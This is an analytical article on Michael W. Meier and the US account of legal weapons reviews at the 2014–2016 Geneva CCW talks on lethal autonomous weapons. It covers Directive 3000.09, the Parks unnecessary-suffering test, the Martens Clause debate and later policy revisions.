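# Michael W. Meier and the US account of weapons reviews at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2016

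## Background: the Geneva meetings, Meier's post and the legal review of weapons

Michael W. Meier is an American lawyer who headed the United States delegation at three meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. States had no agreed definition of LAWS at the time. Most delegations had future weapons in mind, usually described roughly as systems that could identify and attack a target without human supervision. At the meetings, the US delegation explained how American officials review new weapons before the armed forces use them, and proposed that the talks produce a non-binding document on how to conduct these reviews well.

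### The CCW and the three meetings

The meetings were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The United Nations' *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) describes it as an umbrella convention. The main text sets the rules for joining, and the bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. There were five by 2015, and the parties can negotiate more. Protocol IV (1995) bans lasers built to blind people permanently, and speakers in Geneva often cited it as a precedent because states had agreed to the ban pre-emptively.

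Autonomous weapons reached the CCW quickly, and *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) gives the sequence. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted a ban, so her reports come from a well-informed but interested party. Human Rights Watch published a long report on the weapons in November 2012, and the campaign began its work the following spring. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the UN Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded in the debate, and several, including the United States, France, Britain, Brazil and Pakistan, wanted the CCW to take up the subject. Sixteen states supported this at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

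The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel was to chair the CCW's annual meeting in November 2013. He proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts for 2014, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). The parties extended the meeting to four days and adopted the plan on 15 November. They decide by consensus, so a single objection would have blocked the plan.

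The 2013 mandate allowed participants in the informal meeting of experts to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, and required the chair to report on the discussion under his own responsibility. It gave them no authority to negotiate a treaty or to decide whether to meet again. The parties made those decisions at their full annual meeting each November. The 2015 mandate, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was nearly identical. Wareham (2015) records in *Report on Activities* that the chair presented a 27-page report in his personal capacity on the last day of the 2015 meeting, and that the question of whether to continue was left until November.

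The parties' one addition for 2016 was to let participants "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" (the mandate's wording, as given by UNODA) and send them to the Review Conference of December 2016. Review Conferences take place about every five years and set the CCW's future work. The next step up from an informal meeting was a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the formal body through which CCW parties had earlier dealt with landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign wanted a GGE because it would create an expectation of a concrete result and because the UN would translate the key documents into all its official languages.

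| Meeting | Chair | States attending | Permitted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 87 | Chair's report |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 90 | Chair's report |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 94 | Chair's report, and recommendations by consensus |

The attendance figures come from Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016). They were high for informal meetings, and the United Nations (2014) called the turnout at the first one a record. But some participants did not trust the forum. Wareham recalled that in 1996 the CCW parties had agreed only a weak protocol on landmines, after which Canada started the separate talks that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions when the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to deal with them. The campaign said it would consider this route again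 if the CCW talks stalled.

### Meier's career

Meier was an Army judge advocate (a military lawyer) from 1986 to 2009 and retired as a colonel. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Mr Michael W. Meier* lists his posts, which included senior legal adviser at Fort Carson in Colorado and principal deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He then worked at the State Department as an attorney-adviser on political and military affairs, from June 2009 to June 2016 according to Just Security's *Michael W. Meier*. His work there included arms exports, the law of war in American operations, negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty and leading the delegation on LAWS, according to Articles of War's *Michael W. Meier*.

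Meier had worked on the CCW for years before LAWS came up. In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Meier (2014) told the other delegations in November 2014 that this was his tenth year taking part, so he began around 2005, when he was still in uniform. He had worked on cluster munitions, improvised explosive devices and mines other than anti-personnel mines. The United States wanted a binding protocol on those mines but still did not have one in 2014. That experience may have influenced the delegation's later preference for a non-binding document on weapons reviews, though he gave different reasons in public.

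Meier spoke in Geneva for the US government as a whole. The official list of participants for the November 2014 meeting (United Nations, 2014) lists him at the head of a delegation of eight from the State Department, the Defense Department and the staff of the Joint Chiefs. Five of the eight, including Meier, held legal posts. He also delivered the American opening statements at the expert meetings of April 2015 (Meier, 2015, *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*) and April 2016 (Meier, 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*).

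From 2016 to 2023 Meier was the senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the Army's Judge Advocate General, its chief military lawyer. That job included reviewing proposed new weapons, so he carried out part of the American procedure he had earlier described to foreign diplomats. He now teaches at Georgetown University and works as a consultant whose clients include OpenAI.

### Article 36 and the American practice

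For most countries, the duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state party develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, interprets the duty as covering modified weapons too. The article leaves the review procedure to each state, and few states have said publicly that they have one. Major General Blaise Cathcart, a Canadian military lawyer, acknowledged this in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017), the proceedings of a September 2016 conference in Sanremo, Italy.

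Meier sat on the same panel, by then as an Army official. He said the United States is not a party to the protocol and has no obligation under it to review weapons. It has nevertheless reviewed weapons, weapon systems and ammunition since 1974, in a way he considered consistent with the protocol. One practical reason he gave was that the government owes it to commanders, weapon operators and its own civilians to make sure the weapons are lawful.

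There is also a legal reason, which does not depend on Article 36. The United States has joined other treaties that forbid particular weapons, and customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding, applies to it as well. It needs some way of catching an unlawful weapon before it buys one. (Whether the duty to review is itself part of customary law, and so binds the United States after all, is a separate dispute, which Buchan (2026) takes up again in a law journal article on Article 36.)

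The American practice is older than the article. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017), replying to a SIPRI questionnaire, traced it to the First World War, when the office of the Army's Judge Advocate General advised that newly designed armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. The department took this from a 1920 Army history, which adds that pilots still hesitated to use the ammunition because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

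The Defense Department made legal reviews of weapons a standing requirement in 1974. Its Instruction 5500.15, issued on 16 October, required the civilian head of each military department to have his Judge Advocate General review all weapons intended for that department. The Judge Advocate General had to check whether their intended use in armed conflict complied with customary law and the treaties the United States had joined. The Defense Department cancelled the instruction in 1991 but moved the requirement into its general rules on buying weapons. The 2003 version of those rules assigns the review to "an attorney authorized to conduct such legal reviews".

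SIPRI had asked the department about its "review mechanism", and the U.S. Department of Defense answered that it did not have a single one. Each service works under its own regulation:

- In the Army, the Judge Advocate General reviews all weapons. The office developing the weapon supplies a description of its mission and of the effects it should have on a target, and the lawyers can ask others for more, including the Army Surgeon General.
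- In the Navy, the Judge Advocate General works from a memorandum that covers the weapon's parts and crew, the exact plan for its use, its effect on the human body and on objects, and any test results. It also compares the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons that have already had a review. A different office checks compliance with arms control agreements.
- In the Air Force, the Judge Advocate General's office reviews weapons and cyber capabilities, except those in especially secret programmes, which go to the Air Force's General Counsel.

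In each case the lawyer gives an opinion on whether the acquisition is lawful. The lawyer alone cannot attach conditions to the weapon's use, but can advise that it needs particular training or rules of engagement. Defense Department policy is also narrower than Article 36, which covers new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. The department does not specifically require reviews of methods, although it said that a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often look at any new method that came with it.

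### The three questions and the Parks test

Meier set out what the lawyer has to decide in the proceedings of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. There are three questions:

1. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause unnecessary suffering?
2. Can its users control it in a way that discriminates between civilian and military targets?
3. Does a specific treaty or law prohibit it?

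If the weapon passes, the lawyer then looks for legal restrictions on how the armed forces may use it, such as those that apply to mines.

The question of whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon takes the least judgment. A blinding laser fails this test however a state plans to use it. But the answer depends on which treaties a state has joined, so it matters here that the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. Meier said that American reviewers apply the convention against manipulating the environment for military purposes, to which the United States is a party. They do not apply the protocol's articles on environmental damage, which a Canadian reviewer has to consider.

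Very few weapons fail the question about discrimination. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual words the question more narrowly than Meier did, as whether the weapon is "inherently indiscriminate". Cathcart could think of only one possible example of a weapon designed that way, the German V-1 and V-2 rockets of the Second World War. Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, said on the same panel that this left a very large grey area between a weapon that nobody can aim and one that is highly accurate. The US position is that most of this grey area falls under the law of targeting, which the commander on the scene applies when using the weapon. Meier did not think a reviewer had to foresee every possible misuse. This division between weapons review and targeting law seems harder to maintain for a weapon that selects its own targets, because some judgments the commander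 would have made on the spot have to be made during design and testing instead.

Unnecessary suffering is the hardest of the three to define, since no treaty that the United States has joined contains a definition. Meier told the International Institute of Humanitarian Law conference that he still used a guide from the 1990s by Hayes Parks, one of his predecessors. Under the Parks test, a weapon causes unnecessary suffering only if it has a particular effect inevitably or in its normal use, and governments consider the resulting injury disproportionate to the military necessity for the weapon, meaning the advantage they expect from using it. A freak injury therefore does not count, and severe injury alone does not make a weapon unlawful. The reviewer must also compare the weapon with similar lawful weapons already on the battlefield. The passage first sets the threshold at "disproportionate"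 but later raises it somewhat to "manifestly disproportionate".

Meier's example was ammunition for a new handgun that the Army was then buying. When the developers asked for a new round, the lawyers first asked why they needed it. One argument was that the round had to be more likely than the existing ammunition to incapacitate the person it hit, and Meier accepted this as a military necessity. Testing provided data for assessing the injury it would cause: the bullet's weight and its speed on impact, the range, where and at what angle it would strike the body, how deep it would go and how much tissue it would disrupt. The reviewer could then judge whether the extra injury was out of proportion to the need.

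At Sanremo, Moyes objected to this reasoning. He pointed to efforts in the late 1990s to bring medical evidence into the law, and said that balancing injury against military necessity made it difficult to declare any pattern of wounding unacceptable in all cases. Cathcart replied that Canada, which is bound by Article 36, had found the medical data from the main such project, run by the International Committee of the Red Cross, useful, but had rejected the project's approach because it gave too little weight to military necessity. Meier said he understood the concern about balancing but saw no other way to describe the test. Moyes has a point about how much discretion the test leaves, since the government that wants the weapon also judges how badly it needs it. Comparing the weapon with existing lawful ones limits that discretion, but not by much if those weapons already cause terrible wounds.

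## 2014 and 2015: the first proposal and the first account of US practice

### May 2014: human judgment and national reviews

Meier headed the American delegation at the expert meetings of 2015 and 2016. Stephen Townley, also of the State Department, headed it at the first meeting in May 2014 and gave the opening statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. Townley complained that the term LAWS still made people think of a humanoid machine picking its own targets in a complex city. He wanted delegates to consider "the likely trajectory of technological development, not images from popular culture". Wareham recorded that the US also said in the opening session that it would be imprudent to define LAWS so early and that states needed robust policies of their own. The American example was Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy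 on autonomy in weapon systems.

Later in the meeting the delegation argued that weapons do not make decisions. People set the criteria for an attack, and the machine compares its inputs with those criteria. On this view, human judgment enters when engineers design and test a weapon and when a commander decides to deploy it. The Directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies at all of these stages. Most states that spoke preferred the phrase "meaningful human control" for targeting and attack decisions, and by Wareham's account only India and the United States seemed hesitant to endorse it. The US delegation objected that the phrase left out much of what people do when they develop and use a weapon.

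The objection has some force, because design choices do settle much of what a weapon will later do. But a weapon could meet the American standard if people exercised a great deal of judgment while designing it and very little at the time of the attack. When a German law professor located responsibility at the launch of an attack, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the campaign, replied that a launch is the final human decision only if the machine has no authority to decide anything afterwards. The Americans also had a tactical reason to avoid the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch told delegates the following April that anyone who required such control was in effect supporting a ban. States still disagreed sharply about the human role in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

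On the last day of the 2014 meeting, the US delegation said it was interested in further informal talks on how states evaluate autonomous and other future weapons, covering law, policy and technology. The later proposal grew out of this request. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, had already urged states to share best practices on weapons reviews, and the Netherlands and Mexico also wanted to discuss them. The chair listed best practices among the possible ways forward, along with a moratorium on research and a pre-emptive ban. Pakistan objected that each state conducts its reviews alone, whereas it thought the problem needed a multilateral solution.

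### The proposal of November 2014

Meier turned the request into a proposal at the CCW's annual meeting on 13 November 2014. He began by saying it was "premature to decide where these discussions might or should ultimately lead". He asked for at least five days of talks in 2015, one more than in 2014, and said that weapons reviews deserved more attention. Talks on reviews, he said, could identify the fundamental issues and guide states considering any new weapon. They could also produce a set of best practices for the future development of LAWS, which the parties might be able to adopt by consensus in time for the 2016 Review Conference. Because of that possibility, the United States could support extra time for the subject.

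It is a little odd to suggest a document and a date after calling it premature to say where the talks should lead. Part of the explanation is that Meier presented the document as a "first step" to take while states continued to work through the legal, technical, military and ethical issues. Best practices for reviews also do not settle whether the weapons should exist, so a government that wanted a ban could still agree that anyone developing such a weapon should test it and have a lawyer examine it.

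Still, the proposal favoured one side of the argument. Guidance on developing LAWS responsibly rests on the assumption that some states will develop them, and Meier's reference to best practices "applicable to the future development of lethal autonomous weapons systems" made this fairly plain. The proposal also required little of the United States, which had been reviewing its weapons for forty years. A ban would have closed off an option, so the word "premature" served much more to answer the campaign than to limit the American proposal.

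Meier got his five days, but the mandate for 2015 did not mention best practices.

### "Neither encourages nor prohibits"

Meier again gave the opening statement for the United States on 13 April 2015. He repeated that it was too early to decide on outcomes, and he tried to narrow the subject. The mandate referred to "emerging technologies", so in his view the talks concerned future weapons, not existing ones such as remotely piloted aircraft, which have human pilots.

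Leaving out drones was not very controversial, and Russia said later in the week that states had already agreed to do so, but it was harder to justify leaving out every existing weapon. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had suggested studying weapons that already had some autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, to see how people controlled them in practice. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the 2015 meeting that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed. Three days after Meier spoke, his delegation said that US policy permitted human-supervised "lethal autonomous weapons" for certain defensive tasks. Experience with such systems would have been among the best available evidence on whether the American review process worked.

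Meier claimed only that a sound policy process "can help mitigate risk" when a state develops new weapons. The United States had such a process for all weapons, meant to ensure that they worked safely and reliably and that their operators understood them. The Directive added requirements for autonomous weapons, including approval by senior officials. But the opening statement included no example of a weapon that the process had stopped or changed, so other delegations had little basis for judging how much it helped.

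He then said that the Directive did not establish a US position on whether to develop LAWS: "it neither encourages nor prohibits the development of such future systems". This committed the United States to a procedure in which a proposal to develop LAWS would have to meet technical criteria and win the approval of senior officials, and the department would have to assign responsibility for overseeing the work. The position left open whether the United States would ever build such weapons, what it would use them for, and how much human judgment would count as appropriate. The Directive is also the department's own policy, which it can revise without consulting other states and did revise in January 2023.

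A policy that sets conditions for approving a weapon in effect permits the weapon if those conditions are met. Steve Goose, in *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, described the United States and Israel as the only states that had explicitly left open the possibility of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Goose directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch and wanted a ban, but his description seems fair. Germany ruled out acquiring LAWS, and Wareham recorded that Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons.

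The United States differed less from those four states than it appears. None of them supported a ban or any other new law, so they were as free as the United States to change their minds. The United States also had a written policy that others could read and criticise, and Human Rights Watch (2015) acknowledged that very few countries had one yet.

### The Martens Clause

The delegation made its most detailed legal argument on 16 April 2015, in a session on human rights and ethics. The published text, from the U.S. Delegation (2015), names no speaker. Some participants had argued that LAWS were already illegal under the Martens Clause, the principle that humanity and public conscience still protect people in war where no specific rule applies. The delegation agreed that the clause was relevant to autonomy but denied that it banned the weapons.

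The delegation read the clause as a reminder that the customary principles of international humanitarian law (IHL) still govern conduct in war when no specific rule applies. In its view, the clause did not prohibit any particular weapon, least of all one that did not yet exist. The delegation also reasoned that a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it, so a state does not need a rule authorising it. Since states disagreed widely about what LAWS were, it concluded that nobody could say customary law prohibited them.

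The delegation had said much of this in May 2014, and the ICRC had replied that the International Court of Justice regarded the clause as customary law and as an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in technology. Russia also called it an integral part of customary law in 2015. This establishes that the clause is binding, but a binding clause could still just refer states back to general principles, as the Americans said it did, without banning a weapon. Greece was uncomfortable with letting machines decide over life and death. The clause was the only legal principle it could think of that might express this, but it doubted that so general a principle was enough to lead to new binding rules. The US delegation had the better argument on the narrow question of whether the clause already outlawed LAWS.

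Its point about definitions is weaker, because the lack of a definition would prevent states from calling LAWS lawful as well as illegal. China had asked in 2014 how anyone could establish the legality of weapons that did not exist. In 2015 India raised the same difficulty about reviews, asking how a state without a definition would know when gradual improvements had turned an existing weapon into a new one that needed a review. The American process covered all weapons, which partly addresses this problem, but somebody would still have to decide when an upgrade was large enough to require a review.

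The argument also does not address the campaign's main demand. Human Rights Watch wanted a new treaty, which a state can support without believing that the weapons are already illegal. In the session on law, Human Rights Watch said the clause was relevant because the ethical considerations outweighed the IHL ones. It recalled that military lawyers had called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary too. China asked why states had written the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 reviews, which were older than both, were enough.

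The US delegation wanted to keep law and ethics apart, and warned that the talks could otherwise become "a morass of hypotheticals". In 2014 it had dismissed public opinion as a guide to the law, arguing that IHL would then change whenever opinion did. By 2015 it conceded that humanity and public conscience might, over time, indicate "emerging norms and customs". This allows moral objections to become law eventually if enough states act on them. But the delegation also insisted that moral questions make sense only for a particular weapon, used for a particular purpose in a particular context. Someone who thinks a machine should never choose to kill a person in any context would not accept that condition.

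### Novelty as a reason for broader reviews

The same statement contains the best argument for the American proposal. New and very complex technology can have unintended consequences, so the delegation considered it "all the more vital" for states to review operational, safety and policy questions as well as legal ones. In a legal review, lawyers mainly consider a weapon's intended use. If the main danger is that the weapon will do something its designers did not intend, lawyers may well miss it, and engineers and testers are more likely to find it.

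A review's reliability depends on whether testing can reveal problems with the weapon. In 2014 the ICRC asked how anyone could adequately test a weapon whose effects were hard to predict. Switzerland answered in 2015 that a state should not field an autonomous weapon unless tests show that it behaves predictably and within the law. Novelty makes reviews more necessary but also less reliable, because reviewers have fewer comparable weapons and less experience to draw on.

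Different states could also reach different answers. Brazil asked whether each country would develop its own benchmarks. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC warned that states might apply IHL inconsistently, and the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that few states complied with the review obligation and that the process lacked transparency. Shared best practices could have reduced these differences, so the critics' evidence partly supports the US proposal. However, a non-binding document would not have made any state conduct a review or publish the result.

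### The way ahead and the reply by Human Rights Watch

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists the US closing statement under Friday 17 April. The U.S. Delegation began by repeating that the CCW, with its mix of policy, military and technical experts, was the right place for the subject. According to Wareham's summary of the rest, the delegation was open to either another informal meeting or a formal GGE, and again called it premature to decide where the talks might lead. It also wanted the parties to agree in November 2015 on a document, such as best practices or a political declaration, that would set out a review process for all weapons.

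The proposal had changed since the previous November:

- The target date was now the annual meeting of November 2015, about a year before the Review Conference.
- A political declaration was now a possible form for the document.
- The process would apply to all weapons, where Meier had earlier spoken of best practices for developing LAWS.

The delegation added that the document would not endorse LAWS and would only call for a review if a state considered acquiring them. It would be an interim step and would not replace talks on other issues. These assurances responded to worries among other states. India had warned that same day that discussing only transparency would legitimise the production of the weapons, and Pakistan and Cuba had similar fears about the talks as a whole.

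Switzerland also wanted best practices on reviews, and the Netherlands suggested a form of peer review. The United Kingdom welcomed discussion of review procedures but was "not convinced" that additional guidelines would be useful. Because the CCW works by consensus, an ally's doubts could be as damaging as opposition from supporters of a ban.

Human Rights Watch had already replied on the first day of the meeting. Goose called transparency, serious weapons reviews and best practices "desirable – but clearly not nearly enough". One reason was accountability. Human Rights Watch had just published a report arguing that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability for unlawful deaths caused by such weapons, and a review before purchase does not determine who is legally responsible for a death afterwards. Another reason was that governments would probably also use the weapons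 in policing and border control, where human rights law applies. The US delegation agreed that human rights law would matter there, but its account of legal reviews focused on armed conflict.

On the last day, Human Rights Watch said that a mandate covering only transparency and legal reviews "would not be sufficient", though both could be useful parts of a broader one. It wanted a GGE to meet for three or four weeks in 2016. In its experience, the CCW made progress only when states gave a subject that much time in a single year. It also wanted the Review Conference to open negotiations on a treaty banning the weapons, and states to conclude the treaty within a year or two.

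The two sides agreed that reviews were worth having but disagreed about how a modest agreement would affect the larger negotiation. The Americans thought states could settle the part they understood and carry on with the rest. Human Rights Watch feared that the CCW would once again "go slow" and "aim low", and governments could easily have used a document on reviews to put off the harder question. That fear was reasonable, because the United States promised that this was only an interim step but offered no next step or date for one.

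Reaching Critical Will (2015) reported that in November 2015 the parties adopted neither programme and agreed only to hold another informal meeting. The US delegation raised its proposal again at that meeting.

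## The review process Meier described in 2016, step by step

In a statement on weapons reviews in April 2016, the US delegation made clear that by "weapons review" it meant more than a legal review. Meier had said in his opening statement on 11 April that a comprehensive weapons review also covers policy, technical and operational questions. He explained the process more fully at the Sanremo conference that September, and his account appears in the proceedings of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. Much of that account closely follows the wording of Directive 3000.09.

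The legal review depends on the rest of the process. A lawyer can answer the question about discrimination for a rifle mostly from its design, but when software picks the target, the answer depends on how often the software mistakes, for example, a bus for a tank. A lawyer cannot work that out from a description of the weapon. Meier said at Sanremo that the weapon has to be reliable and predictable, and that somebody has to answer those questions before the legal review can take place.

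### Five phases and the safety boards

Every American weapon goes through the defence acquisition process, which covers its whole life. Meier divided it into five phases:

1. **Requirement:** officials decide whether the armed forces need the weapon.
2. **Technology:** they analyse and evaluate how well the technology performs.
3. **Engineering and manufacturing:** the developers turn the technology into a weapon that a factory can make.
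4. **Production.**
5. **Operation and support.**

Officials consider safety in all five phases. If any part of the weapon has a critical safety function, a weapons review board examines it as well. The board's experts compare the weapon with industry and government standards and develop and apply best practices.

For some weapons with autonomous functions, the Directive also requires senior officials to give approval before formal development and again before fielding (putting the weapon into operational use). Under the definition the department adopted in 2023, formal development begins only after the technology phase, so engineers may have worked on an autonomous weapon for some time before senior officials have to approve it.

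### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is the version of the Directive that Meier was describing. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. Three groups are exempt from the senior approvals:

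- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected. Many homing missiles belong here.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

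Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process and a legal review. Cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and unguided munitions fall outside the Directive altogether.

The exemption for defensive weapons seems to fit Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system. If so, the American weapons with the longest record of autonomous operation did not need the approvals Meier was recommending as a model. He told delegates in April that Aegis and similar existing systems were not "lethal autonomous weapons", yet at Sanremo he used Aegis as an example of autonomy that already worked under human supervision. The two remarks are compatible because the Directive, unlike the talks, covers existing weapons.

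Any other autonomous weapon needed the approval of three officials: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. With their approval, the armed forces could field a weapon that attacked without a human authorising each target. Some officers have misunderstood this. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS, a Washington think tank, called him "simply wrong" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

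### What the officials check

The table sets out the 2012 requirements, with one entry from Meier's account where the Directive's fielding checklist has no separate item.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | The weapon, its controls, the tactics and the training have demonstrated this; trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
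| Time limits | The weapon completes an attack in the time its commander and operator intended, or else stops or asks for more human input | Officials confirm that the finished weapon meets the design requirement (Meier) |
| Failure and loss of control | The design addresses and minimises the risk, with safety devices and protection against tampering and hacking | The weapon has enough of these protections |
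| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include possible enemy action | The tests have assessed performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have, and use, training that explains what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans before development, and a finished weapon and its test results before fielding. The plans must aim at a standard of testing that matches the potential consequences of an unintended attack. A weapon that could kill many people by mistake therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could only waste ammunition, though the Directive does not specify how much stronger.

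The most likely reason for having two legal reviews is that a lawyer in the preliminary review can find a legal problem while the design is still cheap to change, but cannot yet know how the weapon will perform. In the full review, the lawyer has the test results, the tactics and the training material. An ordinary weapon gets one legal review, Meier said, although American reviewers look again if a modification changes its function.

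### Human judgment or human control

Both approvals require "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Directive's glossary does not define the phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* of April 2016 records the US view that there was no "one size fits all" standard for human control and that "flexible policy standards" were necessary. The appropriate level would presumably vary with the weapon, the target and the place. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea might need little human judgment beyond the decision to switch it on, while a weapon used in a town would need much more.

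Meier gave two reasons for preferring this phrase to "meaningful human control". He shared the concern of many delegations that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. He also repeated the US delegation's 2014 argument that the human role is not limited to the moment of attack.

The complaint about subjectivity applies about equally to "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will found it unclear how much judgment the United States would require before it considered an individual attack permissible. The American phrase does have one practical advantage, since the Directive connects it to things an engineer can build and test: readable controls, time limits, and a way of switching functions off. These allow an operator to exercise judgment but do not establish how much judgment a particular attack requires.

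People can also exercise judgment over a weapon while giving up some control of it. Nobody steers a homing missile once it is on its way, yet Meier said at Sanremo that homing munitions let their users strike military objectives with greater discrimination and less risk of incidental harm. On this view, a machine that handles the last step can carry out a person's judgment more faithfully. The US delegation later turned this into a legal position, maintaining in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) that IHL does not require "human control" as such and instead seeks to ensure that the use of weapons respects distinction, proportionality and precautions. (These are the duties to attack only military targets, to avoid excessive civilian harm, and to take care in planning and carrying out an attack.) The homing missile is a good example of a weapon whose target a human has chosen, but a weaker guide to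 the weapons discussed at the talks, which choose targets themselves.

### The 2023 revision and the 2026 order

The department amended the Directive in May 2017 but kept the same three approving officials, as the amended *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) shows. The new version of January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), made larger changes:

- **Officials:** The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both approvals. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.
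- **Exemptions:** These now also cover supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, and networked defences located away from the base they protect. The defensive weapons may attack only equipment.
- **Limits on an attack:** The weapon must keep to an intended geographic area as well as an intended time, and its design and planned use must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
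- **After fielding:** The department must monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Tests must also have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.
- **Modified weapons:** An approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different.

Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new text did not radically change the policy and called it an inadequate response to the risks. The policy kept its basic structure of two approvals and still did not define its standard of human judgment. But the rule on modified weapons is an improvement, because software can greatly change a weapon's behaviour without changing its appearance.

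The 2023 text broadened the waiver. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review requirements, but the 2012 text made an exception for the legal review. The 2023 clause has no such exception and covers the whole section that contains both legal reviews. Elsewhere, the 2023 text still requires the military departments to conduct a legal review when they acquire or modify such a weapon, so a waiver probably cannot remove legal review altogether, but it could remove the preliminary one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the clause as a waiver of the senior-level review, which fits this reading.

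On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum ordering another update to the Directive. The department had 90 days to make it and would then review the Directive every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In the same memorandum Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Cuts to testing would also matter for the legal review, since the lawyer relies on the test results.

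### A hypothetical weapon in the desert and in a city

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks any tank it recognises, without asking an operator. The Army must first explain why it needs the drone. It might answer that enemy jamming cuts the radio link to its existing drones. A semi-autonomous drone would not solve this, because the Directive does not allow it to pick new targets after losing its link.

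The new drone needs both senior approvals, even if its developer calls it semi-autonomous because a commander has already selected "tanks" as the target. The 2012 text left some room for this argument because it allowed an operator to select a "specific target group" without defining the term. The argument fails under the 2023 definition, which counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group but not a model of tank.

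In a hypothetical case, the Army proposes to use an autonomous drone only in desert with no civilians. Meier said at Sanremo that the setting always matters, and that a desert with only combatants was "one level" of difficulty. The commander limits the drone to an area of ten kilometres by ten and to 30 minutes, after which it disarms itself. Before development, the officials check that the design can keep to these limits and resist jamming and decoys, and that the test plans are realistic. In the preliminary legal review, the lawyer finds that the Army already uses the warhead against tanks and that no treaty bans the weapon, but must still assess discrimination. Most mistakes would waste the drone on a decoy or a wreck, though it could also hit a friendly tank or a crew trying to surrender.

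Before the drone is fielded, the officials look at the test results and at whether operators understand what it can mistake for a tank. The lawyer might approve the drone but recommend a restriction, for example that the commander must confirm shortly before launch that the area is free of civilians.

In a city, he said, the problem becomes "significantly harder". A recognition error could destroy a bus. Better recognition would not be enough, because a correctly identified tank may be next to a full apartment building. The commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, which is hard to do in advance for every street the drone might visit. The Army could limit the drone to one street and two minutes, but it would then be much closer to a weapon that a person aims. Meier thought that technology might not be able to meet the requirements of IHL in some circumstances,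 such as the offensive use of certain systems.

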